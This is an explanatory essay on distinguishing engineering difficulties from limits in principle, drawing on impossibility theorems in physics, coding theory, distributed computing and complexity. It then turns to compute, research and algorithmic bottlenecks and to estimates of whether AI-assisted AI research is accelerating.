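Lists of things that experts said AI would never do can't show how reliable such claims are. A claim that AI will never do something has no deadline, so it can be proven wrong but never confirmed. Suppose critics make 100 such claims. If AI does 50 of those things within ten years, a list of the settled claims has 50 entries, all wrong. If AI does only five, the list has five entries, also all wrong, even though the critics have been right so far about the other 95.

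Lists of broken promises about AI have the opposite bias. They include only promises with dates, because no one can show that an undated promise, such as "AI will match people some day", has failed.

The choice of tests also distorts the record. People who build benchmarks want tasks that are hard but not hopeless for current models and that a computer can mark. These tasks are the most likely to be solved next, partly because companies can train models on anything a computer can mark. Beaten benchmarks are therefore better evidence of what AI can do in chess, code and mathematics than of whether it can choose a good research question.

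A fairer sample would be forecasts that people wrote down in advance, with a date and a measure. In January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she already considered that much too conservative. The researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought had predicted a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade, and their rough estimate for the model reached that in 2026. Both forecasts were too cautious, and nobody chose them because they had failed. But both were about how fast an already rising number would increase, so neither tested a claim that something would never happen.

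## How can one tell an engineering difficulty from a limit in principle?

For about two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. They failed because no such method exists, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837. Mathematicians also failed for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, but Andrew Wiles succeeded in 1994. In 1800, the failures alone didn't show which of the two problems could be solved.

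A count of failures therefore can't tell a difficulty from a limit. The following steps look for better evidence.

1. State the task, including what counts as success, how much time and money the program may use, and which methods it may use. The answer can change with any of these. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody can afford to compute perfect play, because chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions. Wolfram gives the example of transport, which once always meant moving an object. Now it's often enough to send information at the speed of light.
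2. Look for an existence proof. One working example settles whether the task is possible, provided that it meets the same standard under the same conditions.
3. Look for an impossibility theorem and read exactly what it covers. It may concern every input or only the worst ones, exact answers or approximate ones, and one kind of program or all of them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) argues that such theorems can direct a search even when nobody knows whether a solution exists.
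4. List the ways round. For each assumption in the theorem, ask whether the real task needs it. Then check the easier task too, because it may also be impossible.
5. If there is no theorem, measure how performance changes as people add effort. A single failure shows only where a system stands today.
6. Write down in advance what result would change your mind. People who wait for the result can always redefine the task to suit it.

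When solving a problem exactly is intractable, solving it approximately may or may not be, so the approximate version needs its own check. Finding the shortest tour of many cities is NP-hard, but in 1996 Sanjeev Arora found a tractable method that, for cities on a flat map, gets within 1% of the shortest length, or within any other fixed percentage. Approximation helps less with a version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three true-or-false variables and fails for only one of their eight combinations. Setting the variables by tossing coins satisfies 87.5% of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing noticeably more than that is NP-hard, even when some setting would satisfy all the conditions.

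### Von Neumann's proof and Bell's objection

Physicists have long argued about how to interpret impossibility theorems, most famously in quantum mechanics. The theory usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. Einstein and others suspected that it leaves out facts, called hidden variables, that would fix every result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists thought ruled out hidden variables.

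In *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982), the physicist John Bell recalls reading about the proof as a student and putting the question aside. "But in 1952 I saw the impossible done," he writes. David Bohm had published a theory with hidden variables that gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics for particles moving well below the speed of light. Louis de Broglie had proposed its main idea in 1927, five years before the impossibility proof, so an existence proof was already available in outline.

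Bell traced the conflict to one assumption, which an electron's spin illustrates. In the usual units, a measurement of spin along any direction gives either +½ or −½. Consider two perpendicular directions, x and y, and the diagonal between them. Quantum mechanics relates the averages of many measurements by

average along the diagonal = (average along x + average along y) / √2.

If physicists prepare electrons so that measuring spin along the diagonal always gives +½, the averages along x and y are each about 0.354, and their sum divided by √2 is ½, which matches the diagonal. Von Neumann required the hidden variables to obey the same rule for each single electron. But single results along x and y are +½ or −½, so their sum divided by √2 can only be 0 or about ±0.707, never ±½. No hidden variables can satisfy that requirement, and no experimental result shows that they must. Measuring along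 the diagonal means turning the magnet and doing a different experiment, so there is no reason why the individual results should add up. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, concluded that von Neumann's formal proof does not justify his informal conclusion.

Historians and physicists still disagree about whether von Neumann made a mistake. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that von Neumann claimed to exclude only those hidden variables that fit the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010) also argues that Bell misread him. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, side with Bell and with the philosopher Grete Hermann, who had published the same criticism in 1935. They reply that one can drop the rule for single electrons and keep the rest of the structure. Whatever von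 Neumann meant, his theorem doesn't exclude Bohm's theory, though for decades many physicists believed that it excluded every hidden-variable theory.

Bell ended his 1982 article with the suspicion that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination". He exempted proofs like his own from 1964, which showed that hidden variables can't reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics if distant events can't influence each other instantly. Bohm's theory is consistent with this theorem because it allows such influences.

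Even Bell's theorem is a limit only for some goals. It rules out certain statistics for any local theory, but an ordinary computer can print those statistics because its parts can send each other messages. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015) argues more generally that some no-go theorems stop being obstacles when the question is what people can build.

The philosopher Radin Dardashti's *No-Go Theorems* (2021) explains why such misreadings are common. An impossibility theorem in physics combines a goal with physical assumptions, a mathematical way of expressing them, and a framework such as a particular theory. The proof shows that these can't all hold together, or that they conflict with something else physicists accept, but it doesn't show which of them to give up. People usually give up the goal because nobody has achieved it yet.

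Dardashti's main example is a 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula. They set out to show that symmetries of space and time can be combined only in a trivial way with symmetries that relate different types of particle. They took for granted that a structure called a Lie algebra describes the symmetries. In the early 1970s three groups of physicists combined the two kinds using a more general structure, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. None of the groups was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it. Their theory, supersymmetry, showed that the theorem had left a possibility open, though no experiment has yet found the particles the theory predicts.

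Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions to vary. He says "at first" because the case for impossibility gets stronger if people vary an assumption and keep running into new theorems or absurd consequences. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, writes that physicists both love and hate these theorems for narrowing the options.

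His advice needs some adjustment for software. In physics, the mathematics is a guess about how nature works, and the guess may be too narrow. A program is a mathematical object, so Turing's proof doesn't depend on such a guess. The more common mistake with theorems about AI is to apply a sound proof to a task or system it doesn't cover.

### Shannon's limit and turbo codes

Communications engineering is an unusually clear case because engineers know the limit and can measure how far they are from it. Noise in radio signals and telephone lines turns some 0s into 1s and vice versa. A sender can protect a message by adding extra bits according to a rule, called a code, that lets the receiver correct errors. Before 1948, it seemed natural to suppose that making errors ever rarer would require ever more extra bits per bit of message, so that very reliable communication would be extremely slow.

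The mathematician Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, showed otherwise. Every noisy channel has a capacity, C, measured in bits per second. Below this rate, codes exist that make errors as rare as anyone likes. Above it, none do. For a channel with bandwidth W, signal power S and evenly spread random noise of power N,

C = W log₂(1 + S/N).

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 29,900 bits a second. Doubling the signal's power adds only another 3,000.

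In the late 1990s, modems advertised at 56,000 bits a second seemed to beat this limit, which engineers had put at about 35,000 for a good line. Their calculation included noise from converting the signal to digital form at the telephone exchange. Internet providers had connected to the telephone network digitally, which removed that noise for data travelling to the customer. The formula still held, but it now applied to a channel with less noise and so gave a higher limit.

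Shannon proved that good codes exist without showing how to use one. He showed that codes chosen at random perform well on average, so at least one of them had to be good. To decode a random code, a receiver may have to compare the signal with every possible message, and a message of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. According to *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015), coding theory began as an effort to turn Shannon's result into practical methods, but in its first two decades nobody found a truly practical code that reached capacity.

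Engineers measure the remaining gap by the energy a code needs per bit of message, compared with the noise, in decibels (3 decibels is about a factor of two). The figures below are for an error rate of one wrong bit in 100,000, and the limit is for codes that send two binary signals per bit of message.

| Method | Energy per bit relative to noise | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No error correction | 9.6 decibels | 8.7 times |
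| A standard code on spacecraft from the 1970s | 4.5 decibels | 2.7 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 decibels | 1.12 times |
| Shannon's limit | 0.2 decibels | 1 |

*Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, a 1993 conference paper by Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, introduced turbo codes. The sender adds two sets of check bits, one calculated from the message in its original order and the other from a scrambled version. The receiver has two decoders, each of which works mainly with one set. One decoder estimates the probability that each bit is a 1 and passes its estimates to the other, which uses them to improve its own and passes those back. In the first demonstration, the decoders went through 18 rounds. *Turbo Codes*, published by the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes the result as far beyond what people in the field had thought possible. Other engineers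 soon confirmed it, and *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) notes that turbo codes became standard in 3G and 4G mobile networks.

The table shows the limit and the missing knowledge separately. Shannon's limit stayed at 0.2 decibels throughout, while a better method cut the excess over it from 4.3 decibels to 0.5. A few space missions had already done better than the standard code by using more elaborate codes. In any year after 1948, engineers could calculate the most power that any future discovery could save.

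Engineers could still mistake a limit of a method for a limit in principle. Sequential decoding, a popular method, becomes impractically slow when the energy falls below a threshold, about 2.5 decibels for codes of this kind. Many engineers treated the rate at that threshold, called the cutoff rate, as the practical limit. Turbo codes passed it because they use a different decoder. *On the Origin of Polar Coding* describes how polar codes, invented later, began as an attempt to raise the cutoff rate and ended up raising it to capacity.

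The dominant research programme also contributed to the delay. Costello and Forney write in *Channel Coding* that algebraic codes dominated the field for its first two decades or so but did not turn out to be the way to approach Shannon's limit. Robert Gallager had invented another good family of codes in the early 1960s, but engineers largely neglected them for thirty years, partly because computers were too slow to decode long ones. Engineers returned to Gallager's codes after turbo codes appeared, and by 2001 a refined version came within 0.04 decibels of the limit in simulations. So the 45 years of failure had several causes, including slow hardware and the neglect of a known idea.

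For most mental tasks, nobody has calculated a limit like Shannon's. Kalai and Vempala's bound on hallucination comes close for one narrow case. Suppose it puts the minimum error rate for a model's statements about birthdays at 20%, and the model gets 30% of them wrong. Better training can then remove at most 10 percentage points while the model stays calibrated and keeps making such statements. Nobody can do a similar calculation for scientific research or running a company, so a poor result there could be near the limit or far from it.

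### Agreement between computers

A theorem can also apply fully to a practical problem and still leave engineers with good solutions. An airline keeps copies of its bookings on several computers, which have to agree on who bought the last seat. To reach agreement, they follow a protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging messages. In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on how long it may take. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee agreement in such a network if even one machine may fail.

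Suppose each machine starts with a vote of 0 or 1. Every working machine must eventually make a final decision, no two may decide differently, and if all the votes are the same, the decision must match them. Call a situation open if the machines could still decide on either 0 or 1, depending on which messages arrive when. The proof then goes roughly as follows.

1. Some starting situation is open. To see this, begin with all votes at 0, which must lead to 0, and change one vote at a time until all are 1, which must lead to 1.
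2. If no situation along the way were open, two neighbouring ones would lead to different decisions, although they differ in only one machine's vote. But that machine might crash before it sends anything. The others couldn't then tell which situation they were in, so they would decide the same way in both. That is a contradiction.
3. From any open situation, some unlucky order of events delivers the oldest waiting message and still leaves the situation open. Otherwise everything would hang on what one machine does next, and if it stopped at that moment, the others could never safely decide.
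4. This can go on forever, so the machines may never decide.

The computers can't tell whether one of them has crashed or is only slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it may turn out to have decided differently.

The theorem shows that each such protocol has at least one unlucky order of events, but that order need not be likely. The theorem's assumptions also suggest how to work around it. Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol, which Google and other companies have used, never lets two machines decide differently, however late the messages are. It is guaranteed to reach a decision only if the network behaves well for long enough. In practice, a machine that hasn't heard from another for some time treats the other as crashed.

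Another way is to use chance. Suppose five stuck machines each toss a coin every round and agree as soon as all the coins match. The chance of a match is 1 in 16 per round, so the chance that they are still stuck after 200 rounds is about 2.5 in a million. An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero. Michael Ben-Or published a protocol based on this idea in 1983.

In a 1989 passage reproduced in the blog post *impossibility proofs*, Lynch writes that people can learn from such theorems when to stop trying to improve an algorithm. She adds that most developers will probably keep trying anyway, not necessarily out of obstinacy, since their goals may be flexible. Engineers who know this theorem can choose what to give up, and for bookings a short delay is usually better than selling the same seat twice.

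### Barriers to proving P ≠ NP

Some theorems show that a certain style of argument can't prove a given statement. The blog post *no go theorems* (2013) discusses such results. The most famous ones concern whether P equals NP.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every program access to an oracle, a box that answers questions of one type in a single step. They found one box with which P and NP become equal and another with which they differ. The box that separates them can be one that accepts at most one secret password of n bits for each length n. A program may need to try all 2ⁿ possibilities to find out whether a password of that length exists, but it can check a password it is given with one question. To make P and NP equal, they used a box so powerful that a program with access to it gains nothing from also being given a solution to check.

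Turing's argument about the halting problem still works if every program has the same box, and so do many other proofs about computation. Computer scientists say that such proofs relativize. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also have to hold with the box that makes them equal, and a relativizing proof that P = NP would have to hold with the password box, which makes them different. Both are impossible, so no relativizing proof can settle the question.

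Around 1990, researchers found important proofs that do not relativize by translating logical formulas into arithmetic. This let them use facts about the computation that a black box would hide. But in 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique alone can't settle P versus NP either.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a different barrier in 1994. Many proofs that small circuits can't do a task rely on a property that random functions usually have and functions computed by small circuits never have. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a program can also check the property fairly quickly. That check could be used to tell truly random output from the random-looking output of a cipher. If trusted ciphers are as secure as they seem, no such test exists, so no natural proof can show that P ≠ NP by ruling out small circuits. The barrier rests on the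 assumption that certain problems are hard, which is close to what people are trying to prove.

The barriers rule out certain kinds of proof, so researchers can avoid spending years on an approach that can't work. They are not evidence that P equals NP, or that the question has no answer. Likewise, the theorem about a transformer's fixed number of layers does not rule out human-level software.

### No theorem and no success

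The hardest cases are tasks that people have attempted for years without either succeeding or proving them impossible. Their failure is some evidence of a limit in principle, but how strong it is depends on how likely the attempts were to succeed if the task was possible.

Suppose someone gives even odds that a task is possible, and thinks each serious attempt would have a 10% chance of success if it is. After 20 independent failures, the probability that the task is possible falls from 50% to about 11%. If each attempt had only a 1% chance, it falls only to 45%. If the chance is 10% but all 20 attempts used the same idea, so that they would all succeed or all fail, they count as one attempt and the probability falls only to 47%. Many failures with one method are therefore strong evidence against that method, but only weak evidence that the task is impossible.

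There may also have been fewer attempts than people think. Mermin writes in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (2018) that von Neumann's supposed proof discouraged generations of graduate students from trying to construct hidden-variable theories. If people believe a task is impossible, it may remain undone only because few have tried it.

Estimates of difficulty, like failed attempts, may reflect only the methods available at the time. In 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* challenged readers to find the two prime factors of a 129-digit number, which was estimated to take 40 quadrillion years with existing methods. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994 with a better algorithm and faster computers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so cryptographers use much longer numbers than anyone can factor today and prepare replacements for factoring-based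 systems in case someone finds a faster method.

It is more informative to see what happens when people add effort. The table gives invented error rates, in percent, for three methods.

| Effort | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 16 | 21 | 32 |
| 100 | 8 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 12.8 | 32 |

With method A, each tenfold increase in effort halves the error. This shows no sign of a limit in principle, but reaching 0.1% would take about 200 million times the original effort, so limited resources may prevent that. With method B, only the part of the error above 10% is halving, so the error is approaching a floor of 10%. The floor may come from the method, the data or the test, and someone who had seen only the first two rows could easily have missed it. More effort barely reduces the error with method C, which suggests that this kind of effort doesn't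 address the obstacle, though a different method might remove it.

Research on pictures altered to fool neural networks shows that an apparent limit can be partly a fault in the test. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on a standard version of this problem and raised the best accuracy to about 74%. From the trend, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power anyone used. After testing people on the altered pictures, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer showed the original object. The gap between 74% and 90% remains a problem for current methods, and closing it by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

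In a case like this, neither side can meet the burden of proof that Carlini discussed, but people still have to make decisions. It seems fairest to put the burden on whoever would harm others by being wrong. A bank that relies on a cipher is betting that nobody will find a fast way to break it, so it should have a plan in case somebody does. A company that sells an AI product on the promise that its errors will soon disappear is betting that somebody will find a way to fix them, and its customers can reasonably ask for evidence.

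Both sides can also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. A sceptic might agree that an error is not a limit of the method if its rate halves in each of the next two generations of models. An optimist might agree that it probably is one if the rate stays the same over three generations, each using ten times the computation of the last. They should also choose the test in advance and keep it private, because a developer who trains a model on the questions can raise its score without improving its ability.

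### Five tasks

The procedure gives quite different results for five tasks that people call impossible or merely difficult. The table includes two versions of one task, building a model that never states a falsehood, because the result often depends on how the task is worded. For the halting problem, it matters that the checker must handle every program, since termination provers already succeed with many real ones.

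Whether a limit applies can depend on exactly how the task is defined. Trying every possible 256-bit key is a different task from reading the encrypted message, because the cipher may have a flaw that lets someone read the message without trying them all. Similarly, building a model that never states a falsehood is a different task if the model may say "I don't know" than if it must answer every question. Most people want something between those two versions, a model that answers most ordinary questions and is very rarely wrong, and no theorem rules that out.

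A 30-day weather forecast has to start from measurements available on the first day, which excludes the forecasts that Vonich and Hakim corrected with later weather data. It also has to predict the weather day by day. Predicting whether a whole month will be warmer than usual is easier, and forecasters already do it with some success.

Suppose the month-long project takes 160 hours of skilled work. If errors compound minute by minute, as in LeCun's formula, an agent needs an error rate about 13 times lower than that of Claude Opus 4.6 to finish half of such projects, and nearly 90 times lower to finish 90% of them. These figures are rough, since the model's time horizon is uncertain and real success rates seem to fall more slowly with length than the formula implies. Still, the required error rate depends heavily on what "reliably" means. People do finish month-long projects, though perhaps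 not nine times out of ten, so "reliably" should mean a success rate that competent professionals actually achieve.

| Task | Existence proof | Theorem, law or trend | Ways round | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect halting checker for every program and input, at any cost | None | Turing's theorem, which covers all programs | Allow "unknown", or check only suitable programs | Logical limit | A machine that uses a physical process no program can imitate |
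| Trying every 256-bit key, erasing at least one bit per key | None | Landauer's bound; the energy equals nearly 3 × 10²² years of sunlight | Reversible or quantum computing, or a flaw in the cipher | Physical limit on this kind of search; breaking the cipher is an open question | For the search, a failure of Landauer's principle; for the cipher, a practical attack |
| A model that never states a falsehood but may abstain | A program with a list of checked answers | None against it | None needed | Possible now, but only with many unanswered questions; a more useful version needs missing knowledge | For the useful version, error rates that stop falling unless the model abstains more |
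| A model that never states a falsehood and must answer everything | None | The halting problem, and facts absent from the data | Allow it to abstain | Logical limit and information limit | Nothing short of changing the task |
| A day-by-day weather forecast 30 days ahead, from measurements available at the start | None | No theorem; simulations level off at 12 to 13 days | Forecast monthly averages instead | Probable information limit, not proved | A year of forecasts, published in advance, that stay accurate well beyond two weeks |
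| An agent that finishes month-long projects as reliably as a competent professional, at similar cost | People | No theorem; error rates on checkable software tasks have fallen quickly | Check the work at each stage, or divide the project | No known limit in principle; missing knowledge, and possibly a resource limit | Several generations of models with much more effort and no fall in the error rate on real projects |

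## If only knowledge is missing, what sets the pace at which it comes?

Knowledge may be all that people lack to build an agent that finishes month-long projects, but we can't tell from this when they will have it. Finding it takes researchers, experiments, computation and data, and a shortage of any of these can delay a discovery for years even if no theorem or law of physics prevents it.

### Deciding what to build

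Fred Brooks predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. His reason was that writing code is easier than working out exactly what the program should do, which the customer usually doesn't know either. A payroll program, for example, has to follow tax rules, union agreements and the quirks of the bank's computers, and no programming language makes those simpler.

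If coding takes half of a project's time, a tool that made coding instantaneous would only halve the total. To make the whole project ten times as fast, a tool would have to remove nine-tenths of the work. Fred Brooks doubted that AI would do this because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what one wants to say".

Coding agents are a much harder test of his argument than any tool of the 1980s. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

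| Measure of output | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. The averages also depend heavily on occasional programmers. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app stores since mid-2025, but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months.

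This fits Fred Brooks's argument but doesn't prove it. People still have to review an agent's code before they merge it, and the figures don't show how much of the delay comes from reviewing rather than deciding what to build. They also leave out most software that companies use only internally. The delay may shrink as models improve, since early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained much more from it after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5.

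Fred Brooks's remedy for vague requirements was to build quick prototypes and let customers react to them. By making prototypes easy to build, agents can help people find out what they want without deciding it for them. Brooks also didn't show that programs can never make those decisions. His arithmetic applies to tools that only speed up coding, and an AI that could question customers and judge their answers would do more than that.

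### The rising price of ideas

In AI research, too, an agent can write the code for an experiment quickly, but someone has to choose an experiment worth running. In many fields, good ideas have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

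Suppose each doubling of a technology's efficiency takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before. A team of fixed size that needs one year for the first doubling will need 16 years for the fifth. A team that doubles in size every year can keep up one doubling a year. Outsiders who look only at the results would see a smooth trend and might not notice that each doubling took more researchers.

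Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this reasoning to AI. They cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI's steady progress has therefore depended on rapidly growing effort.

Companies may not be able to keep increasing their effort. Chips and power are physically limited, and companies may also run out of money or lose public support. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If growth in effort slowed, progress would probably slow too, even though the remaining problems were all solvable.

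### How fast the methods improve

Part of the progress in AI comes from better methods, which lower the computation needed to reach a given performance. Researchers can't observe this contribution directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement between older and newer models comes from extra computation and credit the rest to algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), and Ho alone (2026). Some of these estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training.

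| Estimate | What it covers | Saving in one year | The same rate over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5 times | 8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pretraining | 2.5 times | 98 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 243 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages | 3.5 times | 525 times |
| Ho alone | All stages | 10 times | 100,000 times |

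Five years of better methods are equivalent to eight times as many chips at the lowest estimated rate, and 100,000 times as many at the highest. The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Outsiders also have to guess how much computation went into most models released since 2024.

The gap between Gundlach's two figures matters most for the pace of research. Earlier work had estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for training by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments on small networks and searched the literature, but they could account for a factor of less than 100 at that scale. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run.

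A new method's advantage over an old one can grow with the amount of computation used. Suppose the new method needs C units of computation where the old one needs C^1.2. The new method is then C^0.2 times as efficient, which is about four times when C is 1,000 and 100 times when C is ten billion.

When a gain depends on scale, finding and using it takes hardware. A researcher with a small computer may see so little benefit that she drops a good idea. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the benefit from methods that people had already found would stop growing as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the formula

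capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing at all until somebody buys more chips. If T then doubles to 20, capability jumps to 400.

### Can researchers make do with fewer experiments?

Companies also need computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computation that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while experiments and other runs took the rest. Even if AI could do all the researchers' thinking, a shortage of computation for experiments might still slow their research.

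How much it would do so depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation, which economists write as σ. It measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computation to researchers by about σ%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula:

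research effort = (γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the computation available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, human or artificial, and γ is the weight given to computation. The table shows what happens if γ is ½, K stays at 1 and L grows.

| Researchers (L) | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 1.9998 |

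If σ is 2, extra researchers can make up for scarce computation by designing experiments more carefully or choosing more promising ones. If σ is 0.5, research effort never reaches 2, however many researchers are added, because they are all waiting for the same machines. Discoveries would still come, but their pace couldn't keep speeding up without more hardware unless each discovery made the next much easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

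They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace computation fairly easily.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computation with the number of experiments nearly as large as the companies' biggest models. Each operation got cheaper, but models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value their model allows. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments grew too.

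So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. Gundlach's result suggests that many do, since a small test can miss a gain that appears only in large runs. But an AI that was better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones would need fewer large runs.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. The companies keep most of their spending on experiments secret, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but if the ratio shifted over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because their assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. A newer economic model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves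 out this bottleneck, so it can't settle the question either.

### AI research done by AI

AI companies already use their models in their own research, and in 2026 some published figures on how much the models help. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

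These figures call for caution because the companies sell the models and most of the figures measure activity or opinion, not discoveries. In the GitHub study, lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by 30%. The growth in OpenAI's computation shows how much the company is willing to spend on its agents, but not what they have found. METR's survey of technical workers gave a smaller estimate of the productivity gain, between 1.4 and 2 times. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

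Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI's help is strong enough for progress to speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

1. A model that is one point better makes research more productive by some percentage, p.
2. In the past, methods improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold. So p% more research effort should eventually make training about p% more efficient.
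3. Judging by past models, making training 15% more efficient adds about one point.
4. If p is more than about 15, each point leads to more than one further point, and progress accelerates. If p is smaller, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the extra boost fades.

To estimate p, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At the time, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive, and one experiment found that it slowed experienced developers. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain per point is the sixteenth root of 4, or about 9%. One point then leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on.

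By this estimate, AI research was not yet accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make p even lower. But they think p is rising, because better models can help with more of the work.

The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of past progress differ enough to reverse the conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as in Ho's latest estimate, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold is only about 7%, and the current 9% would already be above it. With Gundlach's rate for small models, the threshold is about 42%.

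An acceleration might also be brief or affect only some abilities. Agents are best at improving things a computer can score, such as how fully a program uses a chip, and some of those improvements soon reach a limit.

Forecasters disagree widely as well. In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The questions differ, so the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but they would lead to very different plans.

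### How long would a new paradigm take?

Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that such doubts don't imply AGI must be far off, even if language models turn out to be a dead end.

He supposes that AGI needs a new invention as important as the transformer, which dates from 2017, or as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He then estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the next invention of that importance should take about nine more. One as important as deep learning should take about 16.

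These are middle estimates, and the invention could come sooner. Alexander's figures fit the usual formula for Lindy's law,

chance of waiting more than s years = t / (t + s).

This expression equals ¾ when s is a third of t, so there is a 25% chance that the wait is over by then. That gives three years for an invention like the transformer and just over five for one like deep learning. So someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when believers in language models expect AGI.

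Alexander thinks progress may be faster than this because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously. He also expects a shorter delay between the invention of a new method and its use. The five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and AI companies now have enough computers to train a large model with a new method right away.

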